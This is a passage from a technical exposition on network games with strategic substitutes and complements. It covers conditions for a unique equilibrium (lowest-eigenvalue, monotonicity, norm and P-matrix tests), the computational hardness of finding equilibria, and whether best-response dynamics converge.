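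In every row, φ is half of total activity. This is true of any equilibrium in which the standalone returns are all 1, because a·Ma equals b·a at equilibrium and b·a is then total activity. The equilibrium with the most activity is therefore the highest point of φ.

Bramoullé and colleagues use this to work out the effect of adding a link to a network of substitutes or raising δ. Either change lowers φ or leaves it the same wherever actions are nonnegative. The maximum of φ therefore cannot rise, so the highest total activity in equilibrium cannot rise either.

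Adding a link can lower total action while raising the actions of some players. At δ = 0.4, four players on a line choose (0.81, 0.48, 0.48, 0.81), a total of 2.58. Linking the two end players forms a ring in which everyone chooses 0.56. The total falls to 2.22, but the two middle players do more.

### Stable equilibria

The three equilibria at δ = 0.8 are not equally likely to last. Bramoullé and colleagues call an equilibrium stable if play returns to it after any small enough push, when each player moves gradually towards their best response. Since φ keeps rising during this adjustment, an equilibrium is stable only if it is a strict local maximum of φ. After some small pushes from a saddle point, play never returns to it.

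When all four players in the line are active in equilibrium, shifting their actions by a small multiple of (1, −1.62, 1.62, −1), the eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue, shifts their best responses in the same direction by 1.618δ times as much. This factor is 0.81 at δ = 0.5, so the disturbance dies out, but 1.29 at δ = 0.8, so it grows until the action of player 2 or player 3 reaches zero.

The other two equilibria are stable. A player who strictly prefers to stay at zero does not react to a small change elsewhere, so only the links between active players matter. In (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56) the only such link is between players 3 and 4. The lowest eigenvalue of the active players' network is −1, and 0.8 × 1 is below 1, as stability requires.

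More generally, if S is again the set of active players, an equilibrium in which every inactive player strictly prefers zero is stable if and only if δ|λ_min(G_S)| < 1. So when δ|λ_min(G)| is above 1, every stable equilibrium has at least one inactive player. A stable equilibrium exists for all but finitely many values of δ. Its set of active players is minimal, meaning that no other equilibrium has a proper subset of these players as its active set.

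These results show that we can't assume identical players will act identically. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players, each with three neighbours. In the first, the players form two groups of three, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group. The second is a prism, made of two triangles with links between matching corners. In both networks, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose 1/(1 + 3δ).

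The lowest eigenvalue is −3 for the facing groups and −2 for the prism. At δ = 0.4 the prism has a unique and stable equilibrium in which everyone chooses 0.45. For the facing groups the same equilibrium is unstable, and in each of the two stable equilibria one group chooses 1 and the other chooses 0.

If one player in the facing groups does a little more, all three neighbours cut back, and no links among them soften the response. In the prism, two of the three neighbours are linked. Each one's cut gives the other a reason to do more, so both cut back less than they would without that link.

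In Bramoullé and colleagues' model of crime, each person again competes with everyone else, and their friends' crime lowers the cost of their own. In one example, six people form two separate groups of three friends.

When the cost parameter is 0.75, the equivalent of δ|λ_min| is 0.95, and everyone commits the same amount of crime, 0.041. A harsher punishment raises the cost parameter to 0.875 and the equivalent of δ|λ_min| to 1.025. In each stable equilibrium, the three people in one group then commit 0.042 each, and the other group commits none. Total crime falls by about half, but those three people commit slightly more than before.

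Bramoullé and Kranton report exploratory simulations in which a large proportion of equilibria were unstable, but they had no general result on how that proportion depends on the network.

### The star and the limits of the condition

In a regular network, where all players have the same number of neighbours, the lowest-eigenvalue condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique equilibrium if standalone returns are equal. When it fails, φ is no longer concave and at least one player chooses zero at its maximum. The equilibrium in which everyone chooses the same action still exists, so there are at least two equilibria. In other networks the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

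The four-player star has a lowest eigenvalue of −√3, so the condition holds for δ below about 0.577. With standalone returns of 1, however, its equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1. The centre never chooses more than 1, so each outer player faces an aggregate of at most 1 and always chooses a positive action. Only the centre can be inactive. Between 0.577 and 1, the closed form for four active players gives the centre an action above 1 and the outer players negative actions (1.52 and −0.22 at δ = 0.8). This solution is a saddle point of φ, but it is not an equilibrium because actions cannot be negative. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which the centre chooses 0 and each outer player chooses 1.

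Preciado, Oh and Jadbabaie, in *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks*, state that all players are active whenever the lowest-eigenvalue condition holds. The star is a counterexample, since at δ = 0.4 the condition holds but the centre is inactive.

The gap between 0.577 and 1 depends on the standalone returns being equal. With δ = 0.8 and the centre's return raised to 2, there are three equilibria. In the first, the outer players choose 1, and the centre faces competition of 2.4 and chooses zero. In the second, the centre chooses 2, and each outer player faces competition of 1.6 and chooses zero. In the third, the centre chooses about 0.43 and each outer player about 0.65.

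In general, the two extreme equilibria both exist when the centre's return lies between 1/δ and 3δ. Such a return exists once δ reaches 1/√3, which is 0.577 again. The thresholds match because of a theorem in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016). It shows that the equilibrium is unique for all possible standalone returns if and only if every submatrix formed by keeping the same rows and columns of M has a positive determinant. For a symmetric M, this is the same as having only positive eigenvalues. No condition weaker than the lowest-eigenvalue condition can therefore guarantee uniqueness to a planner who knows the network but not the standalone returns.

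### Networks with two sides

A symmetric network's lowest eigenvalue has a useful second description. It is the smallest value that x·Gx can take when the squares of the entries of x add up to 1. If every link has weight 1,

x·Gx = 2 Σ x_i x_j, summing over the links

The signs of the entries divide the players into two sides, positive and negative. A link within a side raises the sum, and a link between the sides lowers it. The lowest eigenvalue is therefore far below zero when the players can be divided into two sides with many links between them and few within them.

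Alon and Sudakov, in *Bipartite subgraphs and the smallest eigenvalue*, use a related identity. If every player has k neighbours and x is the eigenvector for λ_min, then

k + λ_min = Σ (x_i + x_j)², again summing over the links

The right-hand side is zero only if the two ends of every link have exactly opposite entries. This requires the network to be bipartite, meaning that the players can be split into two sides with no links inside either. The difference is 3 − 3 = 0 for the facing groups and 3 − 2 = 1 for the prism, because any split of a triangle leaves a link inside one side.

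A single link that keeps a network from being bipartite matters less when the network is large. A ring with an odd number of players is never bipartite, but its lowest eigenvalue falls from −1 with three players to −1.62 with five and −1.98 with twenty-one, while its highest eigenvalue is always 2. *Exploiting the Structure of Bipartite Graphs for Algebraic and Spectral Graph Theory* (2014) measures how far a network is from bipartite with 1 − |λ_min/λ_max|, which is zero for a connected network only if it is bipartite. This measure is 0.5 for the ring of three players and about 0.01 for the ring of twenty-one.

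Counting links gives a quick bound. For any division of n players into two sides, Bramoullé and colleagues show that

|λ_min| ≥ (2/n) × (links between the sides − links within them)

The best division of the prism puts seven of its nine links between the two sides, so the bound is (2/6) × (7 − 2), or about 1.67, compared with a true value of 2. For the facing groups, the bound is exactly 3.

The lowest eigenvalue can be far below zero even when only part of the network is two-sided. *Max Cut and the Smallest Eigenvalue* (2008) deals with networks in which everyone has k neighbours. The lowest eigenvalue of such a network is close to −k when some group of players, perhaps a small one, can be split into two sides so that nearly all of the group's links run between them. The proofs in *Combinatorial upper bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of a graph* (2024) use the fact that a network's lowest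 eigenvalue is at least as far below zero as that of any bipartite group inside it. For example, a player with nine neighbours who have no links to each other forms a star with a lowest eigenvalue of −3, so any network that contains this star fails the uniqueness condition once δ reaches 1/3.

Triangles have the opposite effect. The cubes of the eigenvalues add up to six times the number of triangles, so in a network with many triangles the large eigenvalues are mostly positive. Preciado and colleagues combine counts of links, triangles and longer cycles into a bound on λ_min, which they illustrate with Facebook data, including a sample of 2,404 people with about 28 triangles per person. The bound gives a minimum for |λ_min|, so it can show that the uniqueness condition fails but not that it holds.

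Removing a link can therefore make multiple equilibria more likely. If the prism loses one link of a triangle, its lowest eigenvalue goes from −2 to about −2.22, and uniqueness is certain only for δ below 0.45 instead of 0.5. Adding links has no consistent effect either. Bramoullé and colleagues place nineteen players in a circle and link each to the nearest 2, 4, 6 and so on, up to all 18 others. The absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue mostly rises until it peaks at 14 neighbours, and it is 1 when all players are linked.

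Where the links go matters for research by firms, in which each firm can use part of what its neighbours discover. Bramoullé and colleagues start with two towns of four firms, with each firm linked to two others in its own town, and add four links in two ways:

- Every firm gets a link to a firm in the other town. The network is then bipartite and its lowest eigenvalue is −3.
- Two firms in each town get links to the other town, and the remaining two in each town get a link to each other. The lowest eigenvalue is about −2.24.

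Every firm has three neighbours in both networks. At δ = 0.4, the second network has only one equilibrium, in which every firm does 0.45 units of research. In the first network's stable outcome, four firms do 1 unit each and four do none. Total research is slightly higher there, at 4 units against 3.6, but half of the firms rely entirely on the others' research.

### What symmetry supplied

These results rest on three properties of a symmetric network:

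- Its eigenvalues are all real numbers, so one of them can be the lowest. Two players whose influences have opposite signs have eigenvalues i and −i, which have no order. Rokade and colleagues accordingly note that a related condition on λ_min, for convergence of play, applies to symmetric network games.
- It has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If â_ℓ and b̂_ℓ are the parts of the actions and standalone returns that lie along eigenvector ℓ, then φ is the sum of the separate terms b̂_ℓ â_ℓ − ½(1 − βλ_ℓ)â_ℓ². Each direction can then be studied by itself, which is also how a planner can divide up a budget. The one-way chain has only one such direction, (0, 0, 1).
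- All the players climb the same function. Whenever one player switches to a better action, φ rises by the amount that player gains, so a series of such switches can never lead back to where it started.

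## When is the equilibrium unique if influence is not symmetric?

For symmetric networks of substitutes, the condition δ|λ_min| < 1 guarantees a unique equilibrium. An asymmetric network can have complex eigenvalues, which have no order, so it may have no lowest eigenvalue. Even when all its eigenvalues are real, the condition may not guarantee uniqueness.

Suppose players 1 and 2 compete, with weights of 1 on each other. Player 2 also affects player 3 with a weight of 1, and player 3 affects player 1 with a weight of 0.375. The eigenvalues of G are about 1.15, −0.5 and −0.65, so the test would imply a unique equilibrium for δ below about 1.54. But at δ = 1.5, with standalone returns of 1, 1 and 0.1, there are three equilibria: (0, 1, 0), (0.94, 0, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0).

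The problem comes from players 1 and 2, whose own two-player network has a lowest eigenvalue of −1. Adding a player to a symmetric network never brings the lowest eigenvalue closer to zero, so the test for the whole network also covers every smaller group. In an asymmetric network, an added player can bring it closer to zero, so the test may miss a smaller group. Here the loop from player 2 to player 3 to player 1 dampens the rivalry between players 1 and 2, but only while player 3 is active.

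### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

Without symmetry there is usually no potential function to maximize, but we can still work with the players' marginal payoffs. Let s_i(a) = b_i − a_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j be player i's marginal payoff. A list of actions a* is an equilibrium if and only if

Σ_i s_i(a*)(a_i − a_i*) ≤ 0 for every allowed list of actions a

This is a variational inequality. At an equilibrium, a player who would gain by doing more must be at the upper limit, and a player who would gain by doing less must be at the lower limit, so each term of the sum is zero or negative. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every allowed a, it holds when a differs from a* in only one player's action, so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

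If the game has a potential function, the inequality means that the potential does not initially rise in any allowed direction. The inequality also makes sense without a potential.

A game is strictly monotone if, for any two different lists of actions a and a′,

Σ_i (s_i(a′) − s_i(a))(a_i′ − a_i) < 0

Roughly, when players change their actions, their marginal payoffs shift against the change overall. Some players may want to move further in the same direction, as long as the others' incentive to move back is larger in total.

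A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. If a and a′ were two different equilibria, the variational inequality would give Σ_i s_i(a)(a_i′ − a_i) ≤ 0 at a and Σ_i s_i(a′)(a_i − a_i′) ≤ 0 at a′. Adding these shows that the sum in the definition of strict monotonicity is at least zero, but the definition requires it to be negative.

In the linear-quadratic game, a change x in the actions changes the marginal payoffs by −Mx, so the game is strictly monotone if x·Mx > 0 for every nonzero x. The weights g_ij and g_ji enter x·Mx only through their sum, because both multiply x_i x_j. We can therefore replace each weight with their average, (g_ij + g_ji)/2, without changing x·Mx.

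The averaged network is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. For substitutes, the game is strictly monotone exactly when δ times the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue is below 1. In the three-player example, that eigenvalue is about −1.05, so the game is monotone for δ below 0.95. The equilibrium there is unique for all standalone returns when δ is below 1, so the monotonicity condition is only slightly stricter than necessary in this example.

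### Players with private information

Ui (2015) uses the same argument in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities* for games in which players have private information about payoffs or the network. If the payoffs are quadratic and x·Mx > 0 for every nonzero x in every possible state, there is exactly one equilibrium. Roy Radner proved a version of this in 1962 for teams, whose members all have the same payoff. Radner's result also holds for games with a potential function, and Ui shows that symmetry is unnecessary.

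Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat had studied communication in networks and found one equilibrium in which actions are linear in the players' information, but they could not rule out other equilibria. Ui's condition rules them out in networks that satisfy it.

Ui also states that the lowest-eigenvalue test works for asymmetric networks of substitutes. The three-player example above is a counterexample, since it meets Ui's eigenvalue condition but has three equilibria. It does not affect the result that x·Mx > 0 guarantees uniqueness.

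Multiplying a player's payoff by a positive number does not change that player's choices. The game therefore has a unique equilibrium if it becomes strictly monotone after we multiply each player's payoff by a suitable positive weight. J. B. Rosen used such weights in 1965, and Ui extends this approach to games with private information. The drawback is having to find the weights.

### Bounds on the size of influence

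Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, a preprint of an article published in 2019, give three conditions that can be checked directly from the network. For the linear-quadratic game they are:

- The 2-norm of βG is below 1. The 2-norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a list of numbers, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares.
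- The ∞-norm of βG is below 1. The ∞-norm is the largest row sum of absolute values, so this condition limits the total influence that others have on any one player.
- G is symmetric, the actions are substitutes and δ|λ_min| < 1.

The two norm conditions work because they make best responses shrink differences. Suppose there were two equilibria, and let d_i be the gap between player i's actions in them. Limits on actions can only narrow the gap between two best responses, so

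d_i ≤ Σ_j |β g_ij| d_j

Suppose there are two equilibria, and call the difference between a player's actions in them that player's gap. If every row of |βG| sums to less than 1, the largest gap would be smaller than itself unless all the gaps are zero, so the two equilibria must be the same. The argument for the 2-norm is the same, except that it uses the length of the vector of gaps instead of the largest gap.

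The inequality also leads to a weaker condition. Let |βG| be the matrix of absolute values. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives d ≤ |βG|d ≤ |βG|²d and so on, and these powers shrink to zero if the spectral radius of |βG| is below 1. Bayer and colleagues show that this condition holds exactly when we can choose units for the players' actions so that every row sum is below 1, and that the same is true of column sums. A column sum measures how much one player affects all the others.

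In a symmetric network, the 2-norm equals the spectral radius, which never exceeds the largest row sum, so the row-sum condition adds nothing to the 2-norm condition. In asymmetric networks, either norm can be smaller. If one trendsetter influences three people with a weight of 1 and nobody influences the trendsetter, the largest row sum is 1 and the 2-norm is √3. If the influence runs the other way, the 2-norm is still √3 but the largest row sum is 3.

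In another of Parise and Ozdaglar's examples, everyone has some influence but the trendsetter has much more. With complements, the 2-norm condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for β below 0.57, and the row-sum condition guarantees one for β below 0.83.

Neither norm condition depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes. In the four-friend network of Rokade and colleagues, where the friends' weights on one another are nearly equal, the 2-norm is 2.82 and the largest row sum is 2.93, so both conditions require |β| below about 0.35. But if the friends' actions are substitutes, the game is strictly monotone for δ up to about 1.

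### One link in one direction

Suppose player 1 affects player 2 and nothing returns, so that

a_1 = b_1 and a_2 = b_2 + θa_1

where θ > 0 is the strength of the link, meaning β g_21. The equilibrium is obviously unique for every θ, because player 1 has only one best action and player 2 has only one best response to it. The tests give different answers:

- The largest row sum of βG is θ, so the row-sum test fails once θ reaches 1.
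- The 2-norm is also θ, so that test fails at the same point.
- The game is strictly monotone if x_1² + x_2² − θx_1x_2 > 0 for every nonzero x. This fails once θ reaches 2.
- The spectral radius of |βG| is 0, so this test works for every θ.

Monotonicity fails when θ is above 2 because it depends on the sum of the players' reactions. If both players do one unit more, player 1's marginal payoff falls by 1 and player 2's rises by θ − 1, so the sum rises by θ − 2. But player 1 still wants to go back, whatever player 2 does. Two equilibria could exist only if every player who moved from one to the other were content with the move.

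Weighting the payoffs solves the problem. If we multiply player 1's payoff by w, the condition becomes wx_1² + x_2² − θx_1x_2 > 0, which holds for every nonzero x if w is above θ²/4. Changing the units of effort can similarly reduce the row sums. If one hour of player 1's effort makes player 2 work five hours more, measuring player 1's effort in minutes and player 2's in hours lowers the weight of the link from 5 to 5/60. If player 2 also influenced player 1, the same change would multiply the weight of that link by 60, so the product of the two weights would not change.

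### Why the tests disagree

For a pair with opposite signs, such as the gang and the business it extorts, the results are nearly reversed. Let the weights in βG be θ and −θ. The two influences cancel in the averaged network, so x·Mx = x_1² + x_2² and the game is strictly monotone for every θ. But the spectral radius of |βG| is θ, so the test based on absolute values fails once θ reaches 1, because it treats influences that offset each other as if they reinforced each other.

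A one-way cycle of three substitutes is harder still. Player 1 affects player 2, player 2 affects player 3, and player 3 affects player 1, each with strength θ. If all standalone returns are 1, everyone chooses 1/(1 + θ). There is no other equilibrium when θ is at least 1. If player 1 chose 0, player 2 would choose 1, player 3 would then choose 0, and player 1 would want to choose 1 after all. These are the values of θ for which each test guarantees a unique equilibrium:

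| Test | One-way link | Opposite signs | One-way cycle of three substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest row sum | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| 2-norm | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| Spectral radius of absolute weights | every θ | below 1 | below 1 |
| Strict monotonicity | below 2 | every θ | below 2 |
| Strict monotonicity with the best weights | every θ | every θ | below 2 |
| Equilibrium is in fact unique | every θ | every θ | every θ |

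The norm tests are the most conservative. A 2-norm below 1 implies strict monotonicity, and row sums below 1 imply that the spectral radius of the absolute weights is below 1. Strict monotonicity and the test based on absolute weights don't imply each other, as the first two columns of results show. Strict monotonicity allows influences of opposite sign to cancel, while the test based on absolute weights is unaffected by influence that never returns to its source. Monotonicity with the best choice of weights covers every case that the other tests cover, but it misses part of the last column.

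The determinant condition doesn't require symmetry, and it is necessary and sufficient for the equilibrium to be unique for all standalone returns. A matrix M that meets it is called a P-matrix. Equivalently, for any nonzero change x in the players' actions, at least one player has x_i(Mx)_i > 0, meaning that player's marginal payoff has moved against their own change. Adding up the players' reactions is therefore too strict a test, because one player with an incentive to reverse their change is enough.

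In the one-way cycle of three, every submatrix of one or two players has determinant 1 and the whole matrix has determinant 1 + θ³, so all the determinants are positive. In a one-way cycle of four, the determinant of the whole matrix is 1 − θ⁴, which reaches zero at θ = 1. When θ > 1 and standalone returns are 1, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are both equilibria.

The exact test is often impractical, because the number of submatrices to check roughly doubles with each extra player. Parise and Ozdaglar use the P-matrix idea mainly for symmetric networks of substitutes in which some players are more sensitive to their neighbours than others. They prove that the equilibrium of such a game is unique if the highest sensitivity times the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue of G is below 1. In one of their examples, all ten players are linked to one another, and nine have a sensitivity of 0.1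 and one has 0.9. The game is not strictly monotone, but the lowest eigenvalue of G is −1, so the product is 0.9 and the equilibrium is unique.

### Payoffs that are not quadratic

*A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) uses variational inequalities to drop the assumption of quadratic payoffs. A firm's best response might be nonlinear, for example, because it faces a curved demand function. The links are symmetric and unweighted, but the effects along them can differ. Let κ̄ be the smallest curvature of any player's payoff in the player's own action, and κ the largest effect that any neighbour's action has on a player's marginal payoff. The equilibrium is unique if λ_max < κ̄/κ with complements, or if |λ_min| < κ̄/κ with substitutes. In the linear-quadratic game with equal sensitivities, κ̄ is 1 and κ is |β|, so these are the familiar conditions.

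Parise and Ozdaglar object to the version of the condition for substitutes. Melo's proof uses it to show that the game is strongly monotone, which is slightly stricter than monotone. Parise and Ozdaglar give a ten-player game that meets the condition but is not even monotone. Its equilibrium is still unique, so the example refutes the proof but not the conclusion.

The conclusion can fail too, if a player's neighbours affect the player to different degrees. Suppose four firms are all linked. The competition effect is 0.01 between firms 1 and 2 and between firms 3 and 4, and 0.9 between every other pair. The lowest eigenvalue of the unweighted network is −1 and κ̄/κ is about 1.11, so Melo's condition holds. Yet if standalone returns are 1, there is an equilibrium in which firms 1 and 2 produce 0.99 each and the others produce nothing, and another in which the two pairs swap roles.

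Weakening some links can push the lowest eigenvalue further below zero, for the same reason that removing a link from a triangle can, but Melo's proof assumes that it cannot. The corresponding step for complements is valid, because weakening links never raises the largest eigenvalue of a network whose weights are all positive.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Even when an equilibrium must exist, finding it can be hard. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2021) studies this for networks in which each player benefits from what neighbours produce. In its simplest game, players either produce a good or don't, and one unit nearby is as useful as several, so a player produces only if no neighbour who affects them does.

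In a symmetric network, we can find an equilibrium by going through the players one at a time and letting each produce unless a neighbour already does. Then no two producers are neighbours, and everyone else has a neighbour who produces. The method fails for a one-way cycle of three players. Player 1 produces, so player 2 doesn't, so player 3 does, but then player 1 no longer needs to. This game has no equilibrium unless players can randomize.

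Papadimitriou and Peng prove that deciding whether a directed network has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes is NP-complete. We can check a proposed equilibrium quickly, but a fast method for deciding in every case whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. A pair of players who affect each other represents each variable. Exactly one of them produces, and which one it is determines whether the variable is true or false. One-way paths carry these choices to one-way cycles of three players, one cycle for each clause. Such a cycle can be in equilibrium only if an outside player produces for one of its members, and the network is built so that this happens only when the clause is true.

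They then let the benefit depend on the number of producers nearby in any way that never falls. The problem is easy in three cases:

- The first unit is not worth its cost, so it is an equilibrium for nobody to produce.
- Every extra unit is worth its cost, so it is an equilibrium for everybody to produce.
- Producing is worthwhile exactly when an even number of neighbours produce. The equilibrium is then the solution to a set of linear equations in which only odd and even matter.

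In every other case it is NP-complete.

In the version closest to the linear-quadratic game, the good is divisible and each player cares about the total amount that they and their neighbors provide. Player i's best response is max(0, 1 − Σ_j g_ij a_j), where each g_ij is 0 or 1. This is the linear-quadratic game with b_i = 1 and δ = 1. An equilibrium always exists, for the same reason as in games with a cap on actions, so the remaining question is how hard it is to find.

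The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. In the standard example, we have an enormous collection of one-way paths and a short rule that gives the next and previous point for any point. We know where one path starts. That path must end somewhere, but following it to the end may take an astronomical number of steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding an equilibrium of any two-player game with a finite number of strategies. Nobody knows such a method.

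Papadimitriou and Peng prove that finding an equilibrium of the divisible game is PPAD-hard in directed networks, even if actions can be slightly off the best response. They start from two-player games with payoffs of 0 or 1, whose equilibria were already known to be hard to find, and turn each strategy into a player in the network. The player's action represents how often the strategy is played. In equilibrium, a player's own action and the neighbours' actions add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 if the player's own action is positive. This matches the condition that every strategy in use does equally well and no other strategy does better.

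With symmetric links of weight 1, the same game is easy to solve. The one-at-a-time method finds an equilibrium in which some players each produce 1 and the rest produce 0.

The hardness result concerns the worst-case networks. If a norm of βG is below 1, each round of best responses shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by at least a fixed factor, so a computer can find it quickly. That does not help in this game, where any player with a neighbour has a row sum of at least 1. Networks without cycles are also easy, because we can solve for the players in order, as in the one-way chain. Papadimitriou and Peng also give a fast method for approximating equilibria in networks that are close to trees.

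The indivisible game is also hard to solve when players can randomize. Papadimitriou and Peng show that finding even an approximate equilibrium is then PPAD-hard if the permitted error is small enough. *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (Do Dinh and Hollender, 2024) extends this to every permitted error for which the problem isn't trivial.

Some of these games are computationally hard even when influence is symmetric. Papadimitriou and Peng left open how hard the indivisible game is in symmetric networks when benefits can take any form. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) reports that Gilboa and Nisan have since answered one of their questions by showing that, for some simple rules about when to produce, it is NP-complete to decide whether a nontrivial equilibrium exists.

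## Do players reach the equilibrium by adjusting to one another?

At an equilibrium nobody wants to change their action, but that doesn't explain how players get there. To calculate it in advance, a pupil would have to know the whole network and everybody's standalone return. It is easier to imagine that players start anywhere, look at what their neighbours are doing and adjust. Bayer and colleagues treat this adjustment as the behavioural justification for using the equilibrium as a prediction, and show that it can fail to reach the equilibrium when influence is not symmetric.

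### Three ways to adjust

Let r_i again be player i's best response to what the neighbours are doing now, cut off at any limits on actions. The literature studies three main processes:

- **Best-response dynamics.** One player moves to r_i while everyone else stays put, then another player moves, and so on. The order can be anything, as long as every player keeps getting turns.
- **Simultaneous best responses.** All players move to r_i at once, as in the rounds of play behind the walk expansion.
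- **Gradient steps.** All players move a little in the direction that raises their own payoffs, in proportion to their marginal payoffs.

Player i's marginal payoff is r_i − a_i, so a gradient step of size η takes the player a fraction η of the way to the best response. If Ana studies 1 hour when her best response is 3, a step of size 0.1 takes her to 1.2 hours. With η = 1, gradient steps are the same as simultaneous best responses. As η shrinks towards zero, they approach the continuous adjustment that Bramoullé and colleagues use to define stable equilibria.

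### Climbing the potential

When player i moves from a_i to r_i, their payoff rises by (r_i − a_i)²/2. In a symmetric network, the potential φ rises by the same amount. If a limit on actions stops the player early, φ still rises by at least half the square of the distance moved. Every move therefore raises φ, so play can never return to a list of actions it has left.

The four-player line with δ = 0.8 and standalone returns of 1 has three equilibria. If everyone starts at zero and the players best-respond in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the first round takes them to (1, 0.2, 0.84, 0.33), and the potential φ rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.52, 0.87 and 0.93 after successive moves. In the second round, player 1 drops to 0.84 and player 2 drops to zero. Play then approaches (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56), where φ is 1.06. If the players move in the reverse order, they approach the mirror image of this equilibrium, so the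 order of moves can decide which equilibrium they reach.

Ruling out cycles is not enough to prove that play converges. If actions are bounded, though, φ has a maximum, so the sum of the squared moves is finite and the moves shrink towards zero. If every player also gets a turn at regular intervals, all players end up close to their best responses, so play ends up close to some equilibrium. If there are finitely many equilibria, play converges to one of them, because shrinking moves cannot keep carrying it from one to another.

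Bayer and colleagues restate this as a theorem for symmetric networks, and note that the number of equilibria is finite for almost every list of standalone returns. The theorem also allows a player to stop short of the best response or overshoot it, as long as each move cuts the distance to it by at least a fixed fraction. Overshooting does no harm because a player loses as much by going too far as by stopping short by the same amount.

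The potential helps much less when everyone moves at once. Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with four players who all compete with one another, with β = −0.5 and standalone returns of 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.4. If all four start at zero, they all move to 1. Each player then faces a total of 3 from the others and wants 1 − 1.5, which is negative, so they all return to zero and the cycle repeats. Moving from 0 to 1 would raise φ if only one player did it, but φ falls when all four do.

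Half steps avoid the problem. Starting from zero, the four players move to 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and so on, converging to 0.4. In this network, any fixed step size below 0.8 leads to convergence if no limit binds, because steps that small increase φ.

### The parasite and the host

Consider a pair whose influences have opposite signs. Player 1 is a host and player 2 is a parasite. The parasite harms the host, which works harder to make up for it. The parasite benefits from the host's activity, so it does less when the host does more. In the example of Bayer and colleagues, both standalone returns are 1, βg_12 = 2 and βg_21 = −0.5, so the best responses are

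a_1 = 1 + 2a_2 and a_2 = 1 − 0.5a_1

Suppose the host is active, the parasite is not, and they take turns:

| Who moves | Best response | Actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (1, 0) |
| Parasite | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| Host | 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 | (2, 0.5) |
| Parasite | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 | (2, 0) |
| Host | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | (1, 0) |

At first the host supports itself. The parasite becomes active, and the host doubles its activity to offset the damage. The host is now so active that the parasite can stop and live off it. With no damage to offset, the host returns to its original level, and the cycle begins again.

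The only equilibrium is (1.5, 0.25), the centre of the rectangle that play cycles around. Each move strictly benefits the player who makes it, yet play returns to where it started, so no function of the actions can rise with every move.

If no limit binds, a full round of moves multiplies the host's distance from its equilibrium action by minus the size of the product of the two influences, here 2 × 0.5 = 1. Play spirals in to the equilibrium if the product's size is below 1, but if it is above 1, the distance grows until the parasite's action reaches zero.

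A cycle of the same four steps then exists, provided that the host has enough capacity to make the full increase and the parasite chooses some positive amount x when the host acts as if alone. If the product is p, the parasite's best response after the host reacts is (1 − p)x. This is zero or negative when p is at least 1, so the parasite stops and the host returns to its starting point.

### The one-way ring

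The one-way cycle of three substitutes has a unique equilibrium, but players need not reach it. With strength 1 and standalone returns of 1, the best responses are

a_1 = 1 − a_3, a_2 = 1 − a_1 and a_3 = 1 − a_2

and the only equilibrium is (½, ½, ½). Bayer and colleagues start play at (1, 0, 0). Player 3 sees that player 2 does nothing and moves to 1, so player 1 no longer needs to act and moves to 0. Player 2 then moves to 1 and player 3 to 0, after which player 1 moves to 1 and player 2 to 0. The full sequence is

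(1, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 1) → (0, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 1) → (0, 1, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 0)

Influence runs from 1 to 2 to 3, but activity passes from player 1 to player 3 to player 2, in the opposite direction.

Changing the order of moves does not help players reach the equilibrium. If everyone starts at 0 or 1, each player's best choice is always the opposite of their neighbour's, so nobody ever chooses the equilibrium value of ½. The same holds for any one-way ring with an odd number of players. In a ring with an even number, play can settle with every second player at 1 and the others at 0.

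If the links run in both directions, the network is an ordinary triangle, and each player chooses 1 minus the sum of the other two actions, or 0 if that is negative. Any nonnegative actions that add up to 1 form an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Best responses still settle almost immediately. From (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), player 1 drops to 0, player 2 drops to 0.3, and the total is 1, so nobody wants to move again. If player 3 moves first and player 1 second, they stop at (0.2, 0.8, 0) instead. The symmetric network alone therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, but play does reach one, whereas in the one-way ring play can circle the only equilibrium forever.

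### Smaller steps

Both cycles depend on players moving all the way to their best responses. If each player moves only halfway at each step, the host and parasite go from (1, 0) to (1, 0.25), (1.25, 0.375), (1.5, 0.375) and (1.625, 0.3125). After these four steps they are on the opposite side of the equilibrium, at a quarter of the original distance, so they spiral in. The ring of strength 1 also converges to (½, ½, ½) with half steps.

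Parise and Ozdaglar show that if a linear-quadratic game is strictly monotone, continuous adjustment leads to the unique equilibrium from any starting point, with or without symmetry. Suppose for simplicity that no limit binds, and let d be the list of gaps r_i − a_i. Actions change at the rate d, so the gaps change at the rate −Md. Half the sum of the squared gaps therefore changes at the rate −d·Md, which is negative under strict monotonicity until every gap is zero. This sum is not a potential, because a player who closes their own gap may increase the sum by widening other players' gaps.

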